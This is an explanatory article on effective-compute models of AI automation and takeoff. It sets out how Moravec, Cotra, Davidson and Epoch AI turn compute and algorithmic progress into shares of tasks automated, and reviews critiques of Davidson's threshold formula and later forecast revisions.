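# Single-number effective-compute models of AI automation and takeoff

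## How a single quantity of computing power is turned into a share of tasks automated

Single-number effective-compute models estimate how much human work AI systems could do at a given date and how fast that amount will grow. They multiply computing power by a measure of how good the algorithms are to get effective compute, then convert this number into the fraction of human tasks that AI can perform. That fraction then enters an equation for economic output or the pace of research. Forecasters use these models mainly to estimate the length of takeoff, the period between AI that can automate a substantial share of cognitive tasks and AI that can automate all of them.

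These models are attractive because their inputs can be measured. Analysts can count chips, track prices and estimate how many arithmetic operations went into a training run, but nobody has a comparable measure of how capable AI is in general. A model that links computing power to capability lets analysts use trends in computing to estimate how much work AI can automate, provided that the link holds.

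### Effective compute and task thresholds

Most current AI systems are neural networks, large sets of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts those numbers by repeatedly running data through the network. Inference is the use of the trained network. Both use computing power, which engineers measure in arithmetic operations (FLOP). The amounts vary enormously, so modellers usually describe them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten.

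Better algorithms let a developer reach the same result with fewer operations. Write Q for the physical compute in a training run and A for the quality of the algorithms, with A equal to 1 in some reference year. Effective compute is then

C = A × Q

and its unit is the FLOP at reference-year algorithms. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives the illustration that one FLOP with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. On those terms a run of 10^25 physical FLOP in 2025 counts as 10^26 effective FLOP. Physical compute is itself the product of FLOP per dollar and dollars spent, so three growth rates add up. If algorithms improve by 0.2 OOMs a year, hardware by 0.1 and spending by 0.3, the effective compute of the largest training run grows by 0.6 OOMs a year, or about fourfold.

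Davidson's model counts any part of a job as cognitive if a person could in principle do it remotely or if the brain does it. This includes some of a plumber's work and nearly all of an accountant's. Davidson weights each task by its economic value in 2020. He defines AI as able to "readily" perform a task if firms would find it profitable to make the necessary changes to their workflows and could finish them within a year.

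Every task i has a threshold c(i), the least effective compute at which an AI system can perform it. The threshold distribution F gives, for any level of effective compute, the share of tasks whose thresholds lie at or below that level. The automated share x is F read at today's level:

x = F(C)

Suppose an economy has five equally valuable tasks, whose automation thresholds are 10^25, 10^27, 10^28, 10^30 and 10^34 effective FLOP. A training run of 10^29 effective FLOP is enough to automate three of them, so the share is 60%. Another factor of ten raises it to 80%. The next three factors of ten add nothing, and the one after that raises it to 100%. Real models have a continuum of tasks, and the share usually rises smoothly with effective compute. As in the example, steady growth in effective compute can produce fast or slow automation, depending on where the thresholds lie.

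If F is smooth, the share of tasks that AI gains in a year equals the share whose thresholds fall within the next order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute, multiplied by the number of OOMs that effective compute grows that year. If 15% of tasks lie in the next OOM and effective compute grows by half an OOM a year, AI gains about 7.5 percentage points in the year. Forecasters who disagree about the speed of automation must therefore disagree about the spacing of the thresholds, the growth of effective compute, or both.

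An AI system that can perform a task replaces the people doing it only if its owners can run enough copies. Davidson therefore distinguishes "AI can perform x% of tasks" from the more demanding "AI can automate x% of tasks". Training happens once and yields a model that anyone with the files can copy, whereas each use of the model, called inference, requires more compute. Training and inference compute are partly interchangeable, since a smaller model with longer to work on a problem sometimes matches a larger one. In the basic structure, though, training compute determines which tasks AI can perform, and inference compute determines how much of that work it does.

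### From Moravec's flood to a threshold for every task

The roboticist Hans Moravec supplied the image behind these models. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he argued that the computers of the day were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match the human nervous system at what it does best. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) compared human competence to a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Advancing computer performance is like water slowly flooding this landscape. The water had reached the foothills by 1998, and Moravec expected it to submerge the peaks within another half century.

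Altitude in this picture is the task threshold, the water level is computing power, and the flooded area is the automated share. Moravec gave some altitudes for computer vision, reporting that 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) was enough to track a white line, 100 MIPS to follow a road, and 10,000 MIPS to find three-dimensional objects in clutter. His main forecast, however, used a single requirement for human-level performance. He reasoned that robot vision programs needed about 1,000 MIPS to match the retina, and that the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so human-level performance should take about 100 million MIPS. He expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s. He measured computing power by raw hardware speed, with no separate factor for the quality of the programs.

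A single requirement is also what Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, set out to estimate. Her report, known as Bio Anchors, concerns transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. She asked how many FLOP it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020. Most of her weight went on an estimate of the form

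training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F, which here is unrelated to the threshold distribution, is the number of operations the system performs per subjective second, meaning a second of thinking at human speed. Cotra centred it on 10^16, one OOM above her central figure for the brain. P is the number of parameters, centred on about 3 × 10^14. K × P^α is the number of data points a network of that size needs, and H, the horizon length, is the number of subjective seconds each data point takes. H may be about a second for learning to write a grammatical sentence, but years for skills whose success shows only after years. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty, and changing it moved her median requirement from about 10^31 to about 10^38 FLOP. She combined short-, medium- and long-horizon versions of this estimate with three other anchors, based on evolution, the genome and a human lifetime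 of learning.

Cotra's probability distribution over training requirements represents uncertainty about where a single threshold lies. Bio Anchors has one step, from "not yet transformative" to "transformative", at an unknown level of compute. A threshold distribution instead describes many tasks with different thresholds, so it would rise gradually even for someone who knew every threshold exactly. The two are easy to confuse because both curves rise from zero to one as compute increases.

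Cotra recognized that useful automation would begin below the step. She thought systems with short-horizon training could probably automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of the economically valuable work people do, and she sketched how such a system might handle customer service calls. This implies that different tasks have different requirements, though her central estimate does not use them.

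Davidson kept Cotra's requirement, the effective compute for AI that can perform all cognitive tasks, as the top of the scale and added a lower requirement for AI that can perform 20% of them. He interpolates for the shares in between, as he explains in a companion post. He expects compute requirements to vary across tasks because AI has a comparative advantage in some of them. AI does relatively well at tasks that resemble its training, that come with plentiful examples, where memory helps, or where checking an answer is easier than finding one. It may not be able to perform tasks with none of these features until much later.

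*GATE* (2025), a model of automation and growth from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses the same structure and traces it to Moravec, Cotra and Davidson. It arranges tasks from simplest to most complex on a line from 0 to 1. A function f converts effective compute into the share of tasks automated, and its inverse gives the effective compute threshold for each task. Epoch AI calls effective compute a "sufficient statistic" for tracking AI capabilities. In statistics, the term means a summary that keeps all the information in the data about the quantity of interest. Here it means that two AI systems with equal effective compute should be able to do the same work, however their developers reached that level.

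### Four assumptions inside one number

This strong property rests on four assumptions, any one of which could fail while the others held.

Assumption (a) is that better algorithms and more chips are interchangeable. Only the product A × Q appears in the model, so a developer whose algorithms are ten times as good can perform the same tasks with a tenth of the chips. This implies that any later capability could have been reached with the reference year's algorithms and enough compute, though the amount might be absurdly large. Davidson states this explicitly for AI that can do all cognitive tasks, provided that the experts of 2020 have two to five years to experiment with the new compute before the training run. The assumption also implies that an algorithmic improvement saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. If the saving depends on the size of the run (scale-dependent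 progress), A is a function of Q and can't be treated as a separate number to multiply by Q.

Assumption (b) is that tasks become possible in the same order for all systems. A system with more effective compute can therefore do everything that a system with less can do, and possibly more. This rules out a pair of AI systems in which one writes sound legal contracts but fails at debugging, while the other debugs well but fails at contracts. The order need not match the human one. Moravec placed walking above arithmetic in difficulty for machines, although children learn to walk long before they learn to multiply. The assumption is therefore consistent with AI that is far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others.

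Assumption (c) is that the order stays fixed over time. In the single-number models, algorithmic progress can only lower all thresholds by one common factor, A. If developers spent three years gathering programming exercises and put very little effort into household robots, the threshold for programming tasks would still not drop relative to the threshold for folding laundry. If every laboratory's system followed one order in 2026 and a different common order in 2029, (b) would hold at each date but (c) would fail. A fixed order also presupposes a fixed list of tasks. Davidson weights tasks by their value in 2020, and Epoch AI describes its task space as static, with no new kinds of work appearing as machines take over old ones.

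The last assumption, (d), is that modellers can either ignore other inputs, chiefly data, or count them as compute. Cotra counts data as compute. Her formula calculates how many data points a network of a given size needs and counts the FLOP needed to process them. Davidson leaves out data and the practice environments in which AI systems learn by trial and error, and lists the omission among his model's limitations. He suggests that a fuller framework might include a gap that developers could cross with either more compute or better data. He also observes that, unlike the components of effective compute, the supply of high-quality data does not double every one to three years. Epoch AI also sets aside data, along with the question of how far a computation can run in parallel.

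### Why the share matters for output

The meaning of a 50% automated share depends on how well plentiful work on some tasks makes up for scarce work on others. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written s here. When s is above one, abundant work on some tasks largely compensates for scarcity in others, but when s is below one, the scarcest tasks limit total output. For example, if a clinic has free and unlimited scan reading but only two people to examine patients, its queue soon depends on those two people.

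Davidson uses a standard production function from growth economics to put numbers on the effect. Suppose that a fixed workforce spreads evenly over all tasks, that output on each task is y = 1, and that total output is

Y = [average over tasks of y^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1))

which also equals 1. Now AI takes over a share x of the tasks. The workers who did them move to the remaining share, 1−x, where output per task rises to 1/(1−x). If AI does no more than keep pace on its own tasks, output is 1/(1−x) everywhere, and so in total. Half the tasks automated means twice the output.

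Then let the amount of AI labour grow without limit. With s below one the exponent (s−1)/s is negative, so tasks with unlimited output contribute nothing to the average, and only the human tasks remain in the bracket. They contribute (1−x) × (1/(1−x))^((s−1)/s), which simplifies to (1−x)^(1/s). Raising that to the power s/(s−1) gives the highest output the economy can reach:

maximum output = 1/(1−x)^(1/(1−s))

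Davidson's best guess for the strength of the bottleneck corresponds to an elasticity of s = 2/3, which makes the outer exponent 3. Automating 50% of tasks then multiplies output by at most 2^3 = 8, and automating 75% by at most 4^3 = 64. A lower elasticity sharply reduces these limits.

| Share of tasks automated | AI only keeps pace | Unlimited AI, s = 1/2 | Unlimited AI, s = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
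| 20% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.95 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

The calculation assumes that displaced workers move to the remaining tasks immediately. If each worker instead stays tied to a single task, the opposite extreme that Epoch AI also includes, the exponent falls from 1/(1−s) to s/(1−s). With s = 2/3, this lowers the ceiling from 8 to 4 for 50% automation and from 64 to 16 for 75%. The formula leaves out the limits that machines, buildings and land would impose.

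The thresholds of the last few tasks to be automated affect the results disproportionately. With s = 2/3, going from no automation to 90% raises the ceiling set by human labour a thousandfold, and going from 90% to 99% raises it another thousandfold. At 100%, human labour no longer sets a ceiling.

### The loop from automated research back to effective compute

In these models, effective compute drives automation, and automation in turn raises effective compute, because AI research is itself made up of tasks that AI can perform. Davidson applies the same formula to AI research, with research done per year in place of output. If AI performs half of the tasks in algorithm research, the effective research effort at least doubles, and with enough copies running it may rise several times more.

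Research effort turns into better algorithms through a growth law that Davidson and Epoch AI both adapt from economics. With R for research effort, it reads

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−φ)

where θ sets the overall productivity of research. A value of λ below one means that doubling the effort less than doubles the pace, for instance because researchers duplicate each other's work. A positive φ means that improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better. A larger training run raises the automated share of research, a larger share raises R, a larger R speeds up the growth of A, and a higher A raises the effective compute of the next training run.

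AI can raise effective compute in two other ways. It can do research on chips, which increases the FLOP that a dollar buys, and it can raise the output of the whole economy, which leaves more money for computing. Epoch AI points out that better algorithms take effect faster than better chip designs, because they improve the use of every chip already installed, while a better design helps only with new purchases.

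Once AI does all the research, and if the stock of chips is held fixed, whether the loop speeds up indefinitely depends on λ and φ. The number of AI researchers that developers can run is then proportional to A, so R is too, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−φ). If λ exceeds φ, progress keeps accelerating without new chips or more human researchers, which is called a software intelligence explosion. If φ exceeds λ, growth slows down even with every researcher automated. Davidson includes a constraint that this simple version leaves out. Algorithm research needs experiments, which require physical compute, and extra AI labour can only partly make up for a shortage of compute.

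Before full automation, the spacing of the thresholds determines when the feedback loop begins to matter. If the highest threshold stays fixed and all the others are lowered, AI automates the first 20% of tasks earlier and starts to help with research earlier, so effective compute reaches the top threshold sooner and full automation comes earlier. Takeoff still lasts longer, because its start moves earlier by more than its end does. Davidson finds this trade-off in his simulations and treats the gap between the 20% and 100% requirements as the quantity that controls it.

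## Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

The ratio between those two requirements, which Davidson calls the effective FLOP gap, is the main input to his simulation, the Full Takeoff Model. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks. He estimates the time needed to cross the gap roughly by dividing its size, in orders of magnitude, by the yearly growth of effective compute in the largest training run. He needs a simulation because this growth rate changes as AI becomes useful enough to attract more investment and takes over more of the research that improves AI.

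Davidson admits that 20% automation is a fairly arbitrary starting point for measuring takeoff. At 5%, AI might have had only one or two isolated successes, such as driving, while at 50% it might already be transforming the economy. He estimates that AI able to automate 20% of cognitive work could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, since about half of the $100 trillion world economy is spent on labour.

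### How one step leads to the next

At each time step, the model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and uses it to determine the share of cognitive tasks that are automated. In the best-guess settings, 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms is enough to automate all cognitive tasks and 10^32 FLOP is enough to automate 20% of them, a gap of four orders of magnitude. Inference compute rarely limits automation in the model. On Davidson's best-guess numbers, developers who could train AGI could also run about 10 trillion copies of it.

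The automated share then raises output in the general economy, research on chips, and research on algorithms. In each, AI work on some tasks combines with human work on the others through the production function that gave the output ceilings above. Davidson adds a set of tasks that neither people nor AI can do, because they require machines and equipment. His "wild guess" is that unlimited AGI with no additional equipment would multiply GDP by about six and the pace of hardware research by about a hundred. In algorithm research, the chips that run experiments take the place of equipment.

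Davidson estimated from past data how much research spending improves technology. Each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research yields roughly five doublings of FLOP per dollar, and each doubling for software research yields roughly 1.25 doublings of software quality. Economic growth feeds back into training budgets, so if GDP growth rises from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest training run also grows four percentage points faster. Better software, cheaper chips and larger budgets increase effective compute in the next time step, so AI can automate more tasks.

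In the model, human investment follows a schedule that speeds up once, when governments and firms "wake up". Davidson expects this to happen when AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks by value, because the possible gains (tens of trillions of dollars a year) are so much larger than what they were investing when he wrote (tens of billions). After wake-up, the labour and capital in hardware research grow by about 17% a year instead of 4%, and the labour in software research by 25% instead of 20%. The fraction of the world's AI chips that developers use for the largest training run also begins to triple each year, until it reaches a cap. The model assumes this schedule rather than deriving it from what firms would find profitable. Davidson describes the investment rules as "hacky" and lists them among the model's limitations.

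AI research tasks have their own distribution of thresholds, somewhat lower than the one for the general economy. The model applies the same effective compute to both, so when AI can automate 20% of tasks in the economy, it may already be able to automate 40% of those in AI research. In a companion post, Davidson guesses that automating 20% of research tasks would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.3, and 40% by about 1.8. Automation in both areas still depends on a single number, so no improvement can help with research tasks alone. The two sets of thresholds also stay fixed relative to each other.

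### The evidence for a gap of one to eight OOMs

Nobody has measured the gap. Davidson estimates it at about four orders of magnitude, considers anything from one to eight plausible, and calls the evidence from biology and machine learning weak.

If AGI needs 10^36 FLOP, and a training run of 10^27 FLOP wouldn't be enough to perform 20% of tasks, then the gap between 20% of tasks and AGI must be smaller than nine orders of magnitude. Davidson judges that a 10^27 FLOP run, about 300 times the largest when he wrote, would fall short. A lower requirement for AGI would lower the upper limit on the gap.

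The scaling of language models suggests a gap of about five OOMs. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might take AI from 20% of tasks to all of them. He also cites extrapolations in which language models need about four OOMs more training compute to master some standard tests than others. He expects the real gap to be wider because the tasks in an economy vary much more than these tests do.

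Comparisons of brain size suggest a much smaller gap. Among people, a brain 10% larger is associated with about five more IQ points. Davidson extends this relationship, "heroically" in his words, to a brain ten times as large, which would gain about 120 points. That seems ample for getting from 20% of tasks to all of them. A network ten times as large may also need ten times as much data, which would require a hundred times the training compute, a gap of two OOMs. If it needs only a human-like lifetime of learning, the gap is one OOM. Comparisons between chimpanzees and humans give similar figures.

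It is hard to automate just a fifth of a job, because its parts depend on each other and one person usually holds the context for all of them. AI that can readily take over some of the work may therefore need to be nearly good enough to take over all of it, which narrows the gap. But training with a horizon length of ten seconds might be enough for 20% of tasks, while the hardest might need a horizon of a month. Those horizons are about five OOMs apart, so the gap would then exceed five OOMs.

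One weakness of the brain evidence, which Davidson recognises, is that it places people and machines on a single scale of intelligence and so leaves out the tasks for which machines are unusually well suited. Machines and simple techniques have long taken over large amounts of work without coming close to automating the rest. Davidson suggests that we may already have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks that people performed in 1700, mostly in agriculture, by methods that would never have reached 100%.

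A reviewer took this further in the questionnaire *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*. Because the gap runs from the easiest useful tasks for AI to the hardest, the reviewer saw little relevance in how fast AI improves within one domain. AI has already passed the whole human range in some domains before entering it in others. Differences between domains are a better guide, but they give only lower bounds, because any sample of tasks leaves out some of the variety in the economy. The reviewer treated the four-OOM difference between language tests as one such bound. If training by trial and error requires four OOMs more compute than training on text, the two differences could add up to more than eight OOMs. The IQ comparison is also at most a lower bound, and possibly a very loose one.

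If several figures are lower bounds, averaging them makes no sense, because a small lower bound is compatible with a large gap. The reviewer therefore proposed taking roughly the largest. That would be right if the bounds were certain, but they are rough guesses, and the largest of several rough guesses is likely to be too high. The objection is still a good reason to place the gap above Davidson's four OOMs, though it doesn't establish how far above. A wider gap would lengthen takeoff.

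### From eight years to three

Davidson reaches his headline figure in stages, starting with a toy model in which AI contributes nothing to its own development. Effective compute in the largest run initially grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year, partly because developers devote a growing fraction of the world's chips to that run. Once they can't raise the fraction further, growth falls to about 0.4 OOMs a year. The average is about 0.5 OOMs a year, so crossing four OOMs takes about eight years.

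In the full simulation, with more bottlenecks but still no help from AI, the crossing takes about 12 years. Adding automation makes it about 2.5 times as fast, which brings the best-guess result down to about five years. This speedup depends on AI being useful in research well before it can do everything.

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduced a public website where readers can change the inputs and see how the results change. Epoch AI also coded the model and ran a Monte Carlo analysis of 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs. Each input lies between a value that favours slow takeoff and one that favours fast takeoff, with half the probability on either side of the best guess. Some inputs are correlated. For example, draws in which AGI needs more compute also tend to have wider gaps.

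The analysis discards any draw implying that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, and replaces it with a new draw. Draws that combine a wide gap with a low compute requirement for AGI often fail this test, because they imply that AI could already automate the easy tasks. The test lowers the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude and the median takeoff to about four years. Accounting for the possibility that research is much easier to automate than other work lowers the median takeoff to about three years.

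| Percentile | Years from 20% to 100%, general economy | Years from 20% to 100%, AI research | Davidson's own belief, general economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 4.3 | 3 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 14.6 | 20 |

These figures assume that full automation arrives before 2100. The long summary also gives a 90th percentile of about 11 years for the general economy, slightly below the 12.5 in its results table. Takeoff takes longer in AI research because the count starts earlier. By the time AI reaches 20% of tasks in the economy, it may already have automated much of AI research, and progress is already fast. The meaning of "three years" therefore depends on whether the count starts at 20% of tasks in AI research or in the general economy.

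Davidson widened the model's range to reflect his own beliefs. He gave more weight to takeoffs of under a year, mainly because AI might improve in a sudden jump, which the model rules out. He also expected takeoff to be about 30% longer in general, because the model leaves out the time developers need to gather data, deploy AI and reassign people.

The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* give three cases. In the median case, AI crosses a gap of 3.5 OOMs at 1.3 OOMs a year, which takes about three years. In the aggressive case, the gap is one OOM and the speed is two OOMs a year, so the crossing takes half a year. In the conservative case, the gap is eight OOMs and the speed is half an OOM a year, so it takes 16 years. The gap varies by a factor of eight between the extremes and the speed by a factor of four, so the gap contributes more to the uncertainty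 in the total time.

Davidson ranks the compute that AGI requires as an even more important input. A lower requirement leaves less room for a wide gap. AI also reaches 20% of tasks while the largest training run still uses a small fraction of the world's chips, so developers can close much of the gap by increasing that fraction. Lowering the median requirement from 10^36 to about 10^31 FLOP shortens the median takeoff to 1.7 years and moves full automation from 2043 to 2033. The central estimate of three years therefore depends partly on Cotra's brain-based figures.

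Developers with enough compute to run trillions of copies of an AI might instead use more inference compute per copy, letting the AI think for longer, and so reach full automation with a training run one to three OOMs smaller than AGI would need. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and choosing the best helped as much as making the model 30 times as large. Including this tradeoff between training and inference compute brings the best-guess date forward by about five years. The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* thought the case for the tradeoff so strong that the model should include it by default, up to about three OOMs.

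The same reviewer objected to how Davidson treats delays. Davidson accounts for the difficulty of partly automating a job by narrowing the gap, which shortens takeoff. A real delay between training an AI and using it would also change the path, because growth can only run away if the time between an improvement and its use shrinks towards zero. If laboratories always needed, say, three months to put a new system to work in research, progress couldn't keep accelerating without limit, however narrow the gap.

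### Two inputs fix every threshold

The gap describes only two points on the threshold distribution, but the model also uses values between and below them, especially the 6% level at which investors "wake up". The code computes all of these from the gap and the AGI requirement, a variable named "top". If u is the seventh root of the gap, the 50% threshold is top/u^4, the 20% threshold is top/u^7, and the lower ones follow the same pattern. Between these points, the code interpolates linearly in the logarithm of compute.

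A forecaster might decide that the hardest tasks will need a thousand times more compute than she thought, but leave her estimate for the easiest fifth unchanged. She might have concluded, for instance, that full automation requires a lot of trial-and-error training, while language models are still enough for 20% of tasks. Such training can take a lot of compute. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft, had about as many parameters as OpenAI's first GPT model but took about four orders of magnitude more compute to train.

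She enters this change by raising the top from 10^36 to 10^39 and the gap from 10^4 to 10^7. The 20% threshold stays at 10^32, as she intended, but u rises from about 3.7 to 10 and the other thresholds move.

| Share of tasks | Formula | Top 10^36, gap 10^4 | Top 10^39, gap 10^7 | Top 10^39, gap 10^7, lower thresholds tied to the 20% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | top | 10^36 | 10^39 | 10^39 |
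| 50% | top/u^4 | 10^33.7 | 10^35 | 10^36.7 |
| 20% | top/u^7 | 10^32 | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 10% | top/u^8.5 | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 | 10^31.1 |
| 5% | top/u^9.5 | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 | 10^30.6 |
| 0% | top/u^10.5 | 10^30 | 10^28.5 | 10^30 |

Let T be the 20% threshold. Since T = top/u^7, the 5% threshold is top/u^9.5 = T/u^2.5. If T stays fixed while the gap between T and the top widens, u rises and the 5% threshold falls by about 0.36 OOMs for each OOM added to the gap. The 6% threshold, where investors wake up, drops about tenfold, from 10^30.7 to 10^29.7, and wake-up comes about two and a half years earlier. The model therefore makes the easy tasks easier and brings forward an investment boom, even though the forecaster's view of those tasks hasn't changed.

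Wake-up can come sooner even when both of the forecaster's estimates rise. If she raises the top from 3 × 10^29 to 10^33 and the gap from 10^2 to 10^5, the 20% threshold rises from 3 × 10^27 to 10^28, but the 5% threshold falls from about 10^26.8 to 10^26.2.

A critic of the model rewrote this part of the code to break the link. In the new version, the 10%, 5% and 0% thresholds are fixed at about 14%, 4% and 1% of the 20% threshold. The 50% threshold is a weighted average of the 20% and 100% thresholds, with about half a percent of the weight on the 100% threshold. The two versions have the same thresholds with Davidson's best-guess inputs but different ones after the forecaster's revision, as the last column of the table shows. In the new version, the revision no longer changes the date of wake-up, and takeoff lasts about 11 years rather than 8.6.

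The easy tasks account for only part of that difference. In the new version, the 50% threshold rises with the top threshold to 10^36.7, whereas in Davidson's it rises only to 10^35. Automating half the work in the economy is therefore harder than in his version, which by itself would slow the crossing. The comparison is good evidence that the shape of the distribution affects takeoff length, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the thresholds below 20%.

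The link also distorts the opposite case. Suppose AI needs 10^32 effective FLOP to automate 20% of tasks, and a new technique then lets it automate the rest with almost no additional compute. The gap shrinks to about one, u also becomes one, and every threshold moves to 10^32. In Davidson's version, wake-up then comes three years later than in his best guess, because the easy tasks now need as much compute as the hard ones, and full automation comes only a little over a year earlier. When the critic held the requirements for the easy tasks fixed, wake-up didn't move and full automation came 3.4 years earlier. Takeoff lasted less than a year in both versions.

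Davidson replies that if tasks lie close together above the 20% level, we should expect them, other things equal, to lie closer together below it too. This is reasonable if the forecaster has learned something about how much tasks vary in general. For example, evidence that one architecture handles very different problems equally well would be a reason to narrow the whole distribution. The reply is a poor defence in the two cases above, where the new evidence concerns only the hard tasks. The critic accepted that bunching above the 20% level might go with bunching below it, but pointed out that the gap is a separate input precisely because tasks might be spaced differently in different parts of the range.

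The formula also departs from Davidson's view of the early tasks. He has written that the distance from about 1% to 20% is probably at least roughly as large as the distance from 20% to 100%. In the code, 0% to 20% spans u^3.5, which is only half as many OOMs as the gap from 20% to 100%. He chose the shape partly for convenience. When the critic stretched the lower part to fit Davidson's stated view, full automation came a little over two years earlier.

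### Whether a slower takeoff brings AGI sooner

Davidson concluded from his simulations that, for a given difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff means AGI arrives sooner. He thought this would hold even for people who reject the compute-centric framework. In the model, changing the gap to shorten takeoff by two years delays full automation by about three years, because useful AI then has less time to help with research.

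The formula for the thresholds makes this effect larger, but the effect would exist without it. With the top threshold held at 10^36, widening the gap from four to seven OOMs lowers the 20% threshold by three OOMs and the 5% threshold by about 4.1. If the lower thresholds kept a fixed distance from the 20% threshold, they would also fall by three OOMs. Early AI would still arrive much sooner and speed up research, though by less.

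A more serious difficulty is that the lesson holds only when nothing else changes. Evidence for a slow takeoff may also be evidence that AI will be less useful along the way. For example, if we learn that even moderately hard tasks are difficult to hand over to AI because they are closely tied to work that people still do, we have reason to expect both a slow takeoff and a tighter limit on research from human work.

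The critic tried this combination, widening the gap from four OOMs to seven and lowering the elasticity of substitution in research from 2/3 to about 0.44. At the lower elasticity, automating half of research tasks can multiply research output by at most about 3.5, compared with eight before. The critic also removed the option of replacing training compute with inference compute, on the grounds that firms might want only AI that is cheap to run. These changes made takeoff slower and AGI later, with the requirement for AGI still at 10^36.

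These settings may be wrong, but they are coherent, which is enough to show that the claim doesn't hold for takeoff and timelines in general. It describes what happens when a forecaster changes only one input. Applying it to the world would require an argument that the causes of a slow takeoff have little connection with the other things that delay AGI, and Davidson doesn't make that argument.

His claim that takeoff won't last more than ten years unless AGI is very hard to develop has the same limitation. He found it hard to produce a longer takeoff in the model without a requirement of at least 10^38 FLOP. A shortage of good data for the harder tasks could produce one with a much lower requirement, particularly if disappointed investors then cut their spending. The model leaves out both data and investors' reactions to disappointing results, so its results aren't evidence against this possibility.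 Davidson responded that many people haven't worked through such scenarios in enough detail to hold firm views about them. The model can help those people find out what follows from their assumptions, but they are also the most likely to adopt its hidden assumptions along with the visible ones.

A related problem is that automation may create new tasks that AI can't perform. AI that can do everything people did in 2020 would then fall short of automating the whole economy. Davidson suggests lowering the elasticity so that automated tasks lose importance faster, and extending the requirement for AGI to cover the new tasks. But the list of new tasks depends on how long takeoff lasts, so a user would have to estimate the length of takeoff before setting an input used to calculate it.

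### The forecasts since 2023

Davidson's settings produced AGI in about 2040, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), an account of a later model of AI progress. Davidson's report gives a best guess of 2044 without trading training compute for inference compute. Including that trade brings the date forward by five years, which probably explains the difference. Compute and algorithms have both advanced faster than Davidson expected. With newer data, the AI Futures Project puts the model's median in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

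The original inputs greatly understated growth in effective compute. They had it growing about 2.5-fold a year in the largest training run, while Epoch AI's later estimates imply about twelvefold growth, with physical compute rising four- to fivefold and algorithmic efficiency tripling each year. Davidson had assumed that software for training AGI would take two and a half years to double in quality, but efficiency that triples every year doubles in under eight months. He called his assumption conservative and warned that a more aggressive one would bring AGI two to five years closer.

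Davidson knew of faster trends at the time. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* puts the growth of effective compute over the preceding decade at about one OOM a year, close to the later estimate. The model's figure was low because he assumed that progress towards AGI would be slower than progress on existing tests, and that spending on training would grow more slowly until AI had automated a noticeable share of work, which the model calls the wake-up point. In fact, developers raised their spending rapidly before that point.

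Faster growth in inputs accounts for only part of the revision. When one forecaster put Epoch AI's trends into the model and changed nothing else, the date of full automation moved from 2040 to late 2034. Most of the remaining shift came from lowering the thresholds. The forecaster estimated that the leading systems of 2024 had about 10^27 effective FLOP, measured relative to 2022 algorithms, and guessed that they could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. The forecaster then lowered all the thresholds to fit this guess, keeping the spacing between them the same. This put full automation at about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, almost four orders of magnitude below Davidson's figure. With both changes, the date moved to late 2028.

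The guess of 2.5% is the weak point, because neither of its sources measures a share of tasks. One was a set of tests in which AI systems matched researchers on engineering tasks lasting up to a few hours. The other was interviews with AI researchers, who disagreed about how soon research would be automated. If the guess is even roughly right, though, Davidson's lowest thresholds were too high. In his best-guess distribution for the general economy, AI automates nothing below 10^30 FLOP, a thousand times more than the systems of 2024 had. His thresholds for research tasks are lower, but they would have to be a thousand times lower to fit the guess.

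AGI could still require as much compute as Davidson expected, even though AI became useful earlier than he expected. All the thresholds could be lower than he thought, or they could be spread over a wider range. In Davidson's formula, the 2.5% threshold also falls to 10^27 if the 100% threshold stays at 10^36 and the gap between 20% and 100% automation widens from 4 to 6.3 OOMs. At twelvefold growth a year, and with no help from AI, developers starting from 10^27 in 2024 would reach 2 × 10^32, the 100% threshold if all the thresholds are lower, in about five years. They would reach 10^36 in a little over eight. The wider range also implies a much longer time between 20% and 100% automation.

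The model's predictions for the length of takeoff itself have not yet been tested against events. Davidson acknowledges that the share of cognitive tasks AI can perform would be hard to measure, so it would be hard even to say when takeoff had begun. The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* asked for other checks: starting the model in 2012 to see whether it reproduces the following decade, weighting tasks by their value in 2000 or 2010 to see whether the results change, and listing surprising predictions that could be tested by about 2027. The reviewer conceded that starting in 2012 would be a weak test, because Davidson had partly fitted the inputs to that decade.

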